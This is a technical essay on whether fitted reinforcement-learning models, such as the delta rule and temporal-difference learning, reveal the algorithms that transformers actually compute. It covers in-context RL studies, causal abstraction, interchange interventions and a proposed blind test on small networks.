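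In their work on algorithm distillation, Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as a rule that assigns action probabilities to each long history. By this definition, the running value and the weighted sum are the same algorithm, and a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has copied the teacher's algorithm even if it computes its actions differently. Marr would have placed this definition closer to the computational level. The students also needed less data than their teachers to learn a task, so they can't have been repeating the teachers' updates one at a time.

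In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action from a record of earlier plays. Its training involves no values or prediction errors, yet it explores when it collects its own data and acts cautiously when it has only a fixed record. In theory, it approximates posterior sampling, which means drawing one possible version of the task at random, weighted by how probable each version is given the evidence, and taking the best action for that version.

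In the worked run, machine F had paid 1, 0 and 1, and J was untried. If all odds were equally likely at the start, F is the better machine with probability 0.60, and a posterior sampler picks it with that probability. The delta rule picked F with probability 0.64. A modeler with a few short games would struggle to tell the sampler from the delta rule.

### Prediction errors within a single pass

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) gives weights that make a transformer do temporal-difference learning in a single forward pass. The network uses a record of steps through a task to estimate how much reward to expect from a given state.

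Each column of the input describes one step. It contains a list of numbers $\phi_j$ that describes the state, the list for the next state multiplied by $\gamma$, and the reward. A last column holds the state in question, with a 0 in place of the reward. The attention leaves out the softmax, a common simplification. Only the reward entry in each column changes from layer to layer. If $e_j$ is this entry for step $j$, and the update uses a single learning rate $\alpha$ for everything, each layer computes

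$$e_j \leftarrow e_j - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i} e_i\,\phi_i^\top(\phi_j - \gamma\,\phi_{j+1})$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. At the start, $e_j$ is just the reward, which is also the prediction error of a learner that values everything at 0. One temporal-difference update, averaged over all the steps, changes $V(s_j) - \gamma V(s_{j+1})$ by exactly the amount that the formula subtracts. The entry $e_j$ therefore becomes the prediction error for the updated values, and the next layer can repeat the process. The last column accumulates the value estimate with a minus sign, which the output reverses.

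A bandit is the special case in which $\gamma$ is 0 and each machine is a state. For the three plays of machine F, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting value of 0, the network would compute the following:

| Layers completed | Error, play 1 | Error, play 2 | Error, play 3 | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.66 | −0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
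| 3 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Each layer processes all the plays at once, so the number of layers limits how many rounds of correction the network can make, but not how many plays it can use. With 15 layers, the number Wang, Blaser and colleagues used in their demonstration, the value would reach 0.66, close to the plain average of 0.67.

A modeler who saw only this network's choices would probably conclude that it averages past rewards and computes no prediction errors, although every layer computes them. This is because the order of the rewards does not affect the network's values, so it would fail the order test for a delta rule with a constant learning rate. Critics of realism mostly worry that a delta rule may fit a network that has no prediction errors, but a modeler can also miss prediction errors that a network does compute.

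Wang, Blaser and colleagues also found that training can produce these weights. When they trained transformers on many random tasks, the weights consistently converged to the temporal-difference solution, although the same architecture can carry out other methods. That is encouraging for realists, because the training objective required only good value estimates, not those steps. Their proof covers only a single layer. It shows that training keeps the weights at the solution once they are there, but doesn't show that training always reaches it. The input format also favors this solution, because each column already contains the three quantities that the prediction error combines.

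*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) designs a one-layer network for SARSA, a temporal-difference method that learns the values of actions. The last column of the network's input holds the learner's current value weights. The attention score between this column and a past step is exactly that step's prediction error, and the layer sums the steps' features, weighted by these scores. The individual errors never enter the activity that passes between layers, so a search like the one in Llama's residual stream would miss them.

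Training recovered the structure of this design, but the supervision was unusually detailed, because the student learned to copy the teacher's updated value weights. In a blind test, the student would see only choices. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) came closer to a blind test by supervising only the outputs of a two-layer transformer on random tasks. Training produced the weights that the paper's theory predicts for Q-learning, including a mechanism that picks out the best next action. However, the network was specially structured, and the mechanism is only approximate. A temperature sets how sharply it picks, and in the worst case, halving the temperature multiplies the number of training steps needed by 32.

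Transformers can also represent planning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives attention weights that carry out the central step of planning, which is to multiply the estimated probability of each next state by its value and add up the results. Since the architecture can represent either method, training determines which one a network uses.

### Grids and mazes

Fang and Rajan took apart a network trained by decision pretraining, which rewards only correct actions. The network had to find rewards in grids of 25 squares and in branching mazes with 127 positions. Each position had its own code of ten numbers, drawn anew for every grid or maze. Nearby positions had similar codes, so the codes carried some information about the layout but not about the reward's location.

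If the network learned values as Q-learning does, its activity should contain the value of the current position, which is $\gamma^d$ when the reward is $d$ moves away. In the grids, Fang and Rajan could read this value from the network's activity with a linear readout. For $\gamma = 0.8$, the readout was off by only about 0.04 in the last layer. Many studies would have reported a value signal on this evidence without testing further.

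Fang and Rajan then replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance to the reward, and the readout became more accurate. The network can't move diagonally, so getting from one corner to the opposite one takes 8 moves, although the straight-line distance is only 5.7 squares. For $\gamma = 0.8$, the true value is 0.17 and the straight-line version is 0.28. The network therefore seems to represent where squares are, and a readout can turn this into something that resembles a value. In the mazes, the readout worked only within two or three moves of the reward, too short a range to guide a player who may be 12 moves away.

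A separate measure of how much each line of the record influenced the choice supported the attention-blocking result that counted against planning. Lines about places near the current position and near the goal had the most influence, and lines about places in between had hardly any.

In the grids, the network appears to arrange the squares on an internal map, compute the angle from its own square to the goal, and move in that direction, without searching the map for a path. Fang and Rajan could read both its position and this angle by the second of its three layers. Blocking attention in that layer to lines about squares near the current position or the goal made the network's choices worse. The strategy explains shortcuts that would otherwise look like planning. After seeing only a roundabout route, the network took the shortest one in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance,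 often through squares it had never visited.

In the mazes, the best move is down a branch at only 6 of the 127 positions and back toward the root at all the others. The network moves toward the root by default and overrides this only if a line about its current position carries the mark for the path to the reward. Fang and Rajan found that limiting the last layer's attention to such marked lines didn't change the output, while limiting it to unmarked lines about the same positions made the output worse.

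Fang and Rajan dispute earlier claims of planning, including one about the recurrent network trained on the two-step task, although the researchers who trained it had themselves suspected a habit. Fang and Rajan looked for planning only at the moment of choice, so their own conclusion depends on what counts as planning. In the mazes, the marks spread backward from the reward as the network processes the record, which is much like searching for a path in advance. Fang and Rajan also analyzed only the best network from several training runs, so other runs may have ended with different strategies. However, a network with six layers showed the same focus on lines near the current position and the goal.

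### Four predictors and their circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, came closest to testing whether behavior reveals mechanism. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of ten different symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed number of tables that give the probability of one symbol following another.

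To predict the next symbol, a network can use how often each symbol occurs or which symbol follows which. After A B A B A B A, the first method makes A slightly more likely than B, while the second predicts B. Either way, the network can estimate the probabilities from the current sequence, or it can recognize which training table produced the sequence and use the table stored in its weights. This gives four strategies, and Gibson and colleagues calculated the ideal predictions for each.

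They compared these predictions with the network's outputs throughout training. All the networks began by estimating symbol frequencies from the sequence. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 tables then memorized them, while those trained on more switched abruptly to estimating which symbol follows which. Networks trained on up to an estimated 7,000 tables would also memorize them if training continued long enough.

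Measurements of attention inside the networks changed at the same points. Networks that estimated which symbol follows which developed an induction head, a lookup circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next. Networks that memorized the tables compressed the whole sequence into a summary vector that identifies the table, which a later layer decoded. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another sequence, the network predicted according to the other sequence's table.

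So the behavioral classes matched the circuits. The conditions were favorable, because the researchers knew the ideal predictions in advance and could read every output probability. They also tested the networks on sequences from new tables, where memorizing and estimating give different predictions. Behavior was ambiguous when the strategies made nearly the same predictions. With many tables, for example, the networks' outputs resembled both strategies that rely on symbol frequencies.

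In the same paper, Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which makes the lookup circuit impossible. Sufficiently wide networks trained on many tables still learned to estimate which symbol follows which, by storing these statistics in the summary vector. Two different circuits can therefore produce the same generalizing behavior. Ordinary training tends to find the lookup circuit, so a researcher who infers that circuit from the outputs is relying on knowledge of how such networks train.

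### Small transformers that track Bayesian beliefs

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested small transformers on tasks where the exact Bayesian prediction can be calculated at every step. In one, the network saw pairs from a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, then predicted the partner of a new input. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible matchings, and training used 100,000, so the network can't have memorized them all. Its predictions for new inputs differed from the exact ones by only 0.0008 nats on average.

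But the exact Bayesian answer in this task is simple, since every output that hasn't appeared yet is equally likely. A network could give it by crossing off the outputs in the prompt, without representing any beliefs about matchings. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network does anything like Bayesian updating, though it is strong evidence about its predictions. In another of their tasks, the network had to track a hidden state that changed at random and produced visible symbols. This task is harder to solve with a shortcut, and the network's predictions differed from the exact ones by 0.0001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues state that their claim is about the function from input to output.

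*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* looks further inside its networks, 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. They were trained on groups of three symbols that stand for a cause and its two effects. In one set of symbols, each effect matches the cause 80% of the time. If the cause hasn't appeared yet, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 for the matching value. Two agreeing effects give 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and two conflicting effects cancel out. An ideal learner only has to add the log odds from each effect.

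The training never included inferring the cause from both effects for one set of symbols. The networks could still do it, though with errors roughly ten times their overall average. One coordinate of their internal activity followed the direction of the evidence, and the last normalization step, which rescales the activity, turned that coordinate into an approximate Bayesian probability. Changing these internal quantities changed the predictions as Bayes's rule requires. This supports a claim about mechanism better than matching predictions alone could, because the researchers tested both the internal variable and its effect on the predictions.

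### A blind test for bandits

A blind test could combine methods from these studies. The researchers would train a few dozen small transformers, each on the choices of one simulated player. Some players would use the delta rule, and others would count wins or repeat their own choices out of habit. The learning rate should be the same in all the games used to train a given network, because a network trained on players with many different rates would learn to infer each rate from the player's early choices and would have no learning rate of its own for the modeler to recover.

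The researchers need to build a mechanism into some of the networks trained on the delta rule. One group could read the game one play at a time and carry forward only one number per machine. Another could compute the weighted sum in a single attention layer. If both groups imitate the player well, the modeler will receive nearly the same choices from each. The remaining networks would train without these restrictions, and the test would mainly be about their mechanisms.

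The modeler would receive about as much data as in a real study, perhaps 50 games of 96 choices per network, and no information about the players. Before anyone examined a network's internals, the modeler would record the best-fitting learning model, its parameters, and a probability that the network computes a prediction error for each reward. Only the probability tests the inference, because a modeler could describe the simulated player perfectly, for example as a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3, without knowing anything about the network. A second modeler could also run the networks on edited choice histories, which would show how much designed experiments add to ordinary fitting.

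Another team, which doesn't see the modelers' answers, would open the networks. It should meet several conditions before its verdicts count:

- It finds prediction errors in the networks that have them built in, including a version in which they exist only as attention scores.
- It doesn't find them in the weighted-sum networks or in untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues could match untrained networks' states to a Bayesian agent's, so a readout alone will raise false alarms.
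- It shows that editing a supposed prediction error changes later choices by the amount that the delta rule predicts.
- It examines several training runs for each simulated player, because runs that make the same choices may differ inside.

The result should be compared with the base rate, the share of all the networks that compute prediction errors. Suppose 14 of 40 unrestricted networks (35%) do. If the delta rule is the best-fitting model for 30 of the 40, and 12 of those 30 compute prediction errors, a good fit raises the probability that a network computes them from 0.35 to 0.40, which is very weak evidence. If the delta rule is the best-fitting model for only 15, and 12 of those compute prediction errors, the probability rises to 0.80, and realists would have a strong case for networks of this kind.

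### From small networks to large language models

The small-network results show that a transformer can compute prediction errors in one pass, and that a transformer can learn quickly from reward without using option values or planning. These results refute any claim that a certain behavior must come from a certain mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a good fit is misleading in a large language model.

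One reason is that each small network was trained on only one family of tasks, while a language model learned mostly from text in which bandit games are rare. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, the number of training tables determined which mechanism developed, and nobody knows the equivalent number for slot-machine prompts. A language model might recognize a psychology experiment and continue it the way such text usually goes, estimate the payouts from the record, or do some of both.

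Another difference is that the transformers of Wang, Blaser and colleagues receive each step as a column of numbers, while a language model first has to find the choices and rewards in sentences. Because these transformers' attention has no softmax, exact proofs are also easier than they would be for a commercial model.

Some mechanisms appear in both small networks and language models. Researchers first identified induction heads in language models, and there is evidence that these models also use summary vectors for tasks, although Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had traced a complete circuit for the vectors in these models. Small networks are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about large ones. For instance, an induction head's averaging is closer to a weighted sum over the prompt than to a running value.

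Researchers could also repeat the blind test on larger and larger transformers, then on open language models given extra training on the simulated players' choices, to measure how the results change with size. At each step, it would be harder to work out which algorithm the network runs, and the conclusions would be less certain. If a good fit was about as informative at every size, it would be more reasonable to apply the same figure to a commercial model. There would be little basis for extending it to Claude if the figure changed a lot between a three-layer network and a small language model.

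## When a network counts as running an algorithm

In a blind test on small networks, the team that examines the networks' internals needs a criterion for deciding whether a network computes prediction errors. Researchers don't agree on one, so part of the dispute over fitted models is about what "running an algorithm" means. By Laskin and colleagues' definition, a network runs a delta rule if the rule predicts every choice the network makes, but most researchers who look inside networks require more than that.

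### Three standards

The usual standards, from weakest to strongest, are:

- *Same choices.* The network and the algorithm give the same output for every input.
- *Decodable variables.* Researchers can also calculate the algorithm's intermediate values, such as the value of machine F, from the network's activity.
- *Matching interventions.* Changing a value inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

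In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it matches the network's choices. They want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's steps to match the network's activity layer by layer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to represent the thing incorrectly. Successful decoding shows only that the first condition is met.

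The standard of matching interventions has a formal version called causal abstraction. Let $N_i$ be the network after an intervention $i$, and let $\omega(i)$ be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $A$. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Then $A$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ if, for every intervention that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

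Running the edited network and translating the result must give the same answer as running the edited algorithm.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity $h$ that supposedly holds a variable $V$. Then they run it on another input, the base, and put the recorded activity in place of the base's own. The score is the share of all pairs of inputs for which network and algorithm agree after the swap:

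$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\,A(b;\,V \leftarrow V(s)) = N(b;\,h \leftarrow h(s))\,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input. The name is short for interchange intervention accuracy. In a bandit task, one would compare choice probabilities instead of counting exact matches.

### Swapping a value between two games

The base game is the worked run, in which machine F ended with a value of 0.6185. In the source game, F pays nothing three times and ends with a value of 0.1715. As before, the learning rate is 0.3, the inverse temperature is 5, and machine J has a value of 0.5. The researcher takes the value the network forms when it processes play 3 and replaces it with the value from the source game, leaving the network's record of the rewards unchanged. The table gives the probability of choosing F.

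| Choice | No edit | Edited network with a running value | Edited network with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Play 5, after F pays 1 on play 4 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

Both networks pass the test at play 4, because both form a total at that point and use it to choose. At play 5, the running-value network updates the planted 0.1715 to 0.42 and uses that to choose. The other network adds up the four real rewards in the list, so the planted total doesn't affect its choice.

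An intervention can distinguish two networks that no record of choices could. Demircan and colleagues' interventions in Llama didn't do this, because the researchers didn't insert a value from another game and check that the choice changed by the right amount.

### A different map for the same network

The weighted-sum network fails only if the value after play 3 must be stored in one place. The researcher can instead treat the network's entries for plays 1 to 3 together as that value. Replacing all three with the entries from the source game then lowers the probability at play 5 to 0.40, as the delta rule requires.

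The network can even pass a test for a prediction error, although none of its own steps computes one. Here the error is the entry for play 4 minus the weighted sum of the earlier entries, which is 1 − 0.6185 = 0.3815 in the base game. If F also pays nothing on play 4 of the source game, the error there is −0.1715. According to the delta rule, replacing the base game's error with this one should give F a value of 0.6185 − 0.3 × 0.1715 = 0.567. In the network, this means setting the entry for play 4 to 0.447, which also brings the network's weighted sum to 0.567. The map used in this test is linear and invertible.

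No play of F ever pays 0.447, so asking the network what F paid on play 4 would probably reveal the edit. But the interchange score for choices wouldn't detect it.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, a logic circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. One version computes "same or different" for each pair and compares the results. A second computes the relation for only one pair and gets the final answer directly from all four objects. A change of variables turns one circuit into the other. Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the two-step algorithm in a minimal sense, relative to the allowed maps, but deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation of the circuit.

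### How many algorithms pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often such criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which made it small enough to search exhaustively.

One study started from two algorithms that compute XOR with simpler logic gates and looked for groups of neurons that could act as each gate. A mapping counted only if its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. In one network, the researchers found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm. Working in the opposite direction, they found 85 circuits, which are parts of the same network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could label the neurons of each circuit with logic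 gates in about 536 consistent ways.

The 159 is the more troubling number. The labels only had to be consistent with the neurons' activity, and many differ in ways that never matter. In one list of 24 labelings from a similar network, two differ only in whether one neuron computes "NAND or NOR" or copies NAND. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR is 1 only when both are 0, so NAND is 1 whenever NOR is 1 and the two labels always agree.

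Méloux and colleagues also tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth against that similar network. All 56 give the same outputs, so the network's answers alone could not exclude any of them. Interventions excluded all but four.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. The ambiguity shrank when a network had to compute several gates at once, at least up to four. A language model performs far more tasks than that, which may reduce the ambiguity, but it is also vastly larger.

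*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits for the same behavior also exist in Pythia, a family of open language models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Those circuits were functionally interchangeable, so their differences may not matter much, but the competing circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models from three families and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds for bandits, a mechanism is hardest to identify on trials where the two machines look equally good.

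### Maps without limits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task if the map between them can use any invertible function. The map applies this function to a layer's activity and then assigns parts of the result to the algorithm's variables.

The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, and that every layer's activity still determines the input. It also assumes that every output can be reached from every layer and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a complicated enough map can compute from the activity what the algorithm's variable would have been. The map can then change the activity so that the network produces the algorithm's answer, which means the map itself is doing the algorithm's computation.

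Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. Pythia models had to predict the next word of a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm on nearly every intervention in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The equivalent for bandit tasks would be to conclude that an untrained transformer runs the delta rule.

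### Three replies

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones or to rotations. This excludes the most extreme cases, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it isn't enough. For example, a language model could have an added neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on the model's output. Another direction in the model's activity decides whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A map can tie the two together by choosing a direction halfway between them. Swapping in activity along that direction from a sentence about a woman then pushes the verb toward "are", although the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

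Sutter, Yao and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such features in pretrained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Bandit tasks seem to have the same problem. Some direction in a language model's activity must favor the answer F, and others surely encode past wins. A map that combined these directions could produce a convincing "value of F" that the model doesn't use.

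A better restriction follows from the realist's claim. If the network stores a value and corrects it, the value after play 3 should be in one place, and later steps should read it from there. The weighted-sum network fails this test at play 5.

Another reply is to require that the map work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested maps on names that hadn't occurred in training, the maps failed. Geiger and colleagues consider this the most important requirement, because an explanation should predict how a system will behave in new circumstances. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. For a bandit, researchers could find the map in games with two machines that pay dollars and test it in games with four machines that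 pay gold. This test would expose an overfitted map, but it wouldn't rule out the map that reads a running value into the weighted sum, because that map's formula holds in every game.

The remaining reply is to accept approximation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes approximate causal abstraction, in which the algorithm may differ from the network by up to a stated error. Any realistic claim about a language model needs this allowance, since a network with billions of weights won't match a two-parameter rule exactly. Geiger and colleagues add that a simple algorithm that is nearly right may explain a network better than an exact one that reproduces all the network's mistakes.

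But a tolerance can also admit more than one algorithm. In the swap at play 4, the delta rule predicts that the probability of choosing F falls from 0.64 to 0.16. For a learner that only counts wins and losses, it would fall from 0.62 to 0.18. A researcher who tolerated errors of 0.03 would have to accept both, so the tolerance has to be smaller than the difference between their predictions, or the games have to be longer.

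### What each position can still claim

The realist needs only a good approximate mapping, as long as the researcher fixes the kind of mapping in advance, tests it on new games and shows that it fails on untrained and weighted-sum networks. The claim that such a mapping exists could turn out false, which makes it worth testing. Nobody has yet established it for a language model playing a bandit.

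A stronger form of realism holds that the network contains one true algorithm, which the evidence will reveal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend something close to this when they say that a network's internal computations are its own explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replies that a realist then needs evidence that singles out one algorithm. Preferring the simplest algorithm isn't always enough. In one of that paper's examples, a symmetry of the network swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. Since four formulas remain even for a network this small, the stronger realism has little support so far.

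As an as-if theorist can point out, researchers choose the mapping, so "this network runs a delta rule" partly describes how they decided to group its activity. But once they have fixed where in the network the value must be, their hopes don't affect whether the edited network picks F with probability 0.40 or 0.76.

The skeptic argues that the ambiguity has moved inside the network. The map from activity to variables now plays the role of Anderson's translation between theories, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues' theorem shows how much freedom there is in choosing that map. This objection holds against anyone who reports only a high interchange score. It is weaker as a claim that looking inside doesn't help, because interventions ruled out 52 formulas that outputs could never rule out. Some ambiguity remains, but the modest realist is right that a declared mapping can fail.

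### If no compact algorithm exists

All three positions could be about an algorithm that doesn't exist. Méloux and colleagues note that the search for mechanisms assumes some algorithm much simpler than the network explains its behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a version of this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They think the field can't succeed without it, but concede that networks may sometimes rely on memorized answers or a collection of faulty heuristics.

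Language models seem to use compact methods for some tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Behavior on bandit tasks looks less consistent, since GPT-4o mini followed different strategies depending on whether it received the same history as a chat or as a list.

Suppose a language model scored machine F by adding two heuristics, 0.3 times the latest reward and 0.7 times the share of plays that won. After 5 plays, the latest reward would have a weight of 0.44 and the one before it 0.14. After 50 plays, the weights would be 0.31 and 0.01. A delta rule that gave the latest reward a weight of 0.44 would give the previous one 0.25, so no learning rate fits either case exactly. As with the Bayesian learner for fixed odds, the best-fitting rate would only approximate the weights and would change with the length of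 the game.

The fitted model would still be useful, as a straight line is for describing a short stretch of a curve. But nothing in the network would correspond to the model's learning rate, and researchers would have to estimate that rate again whenever the prompt or the length of the game changed.
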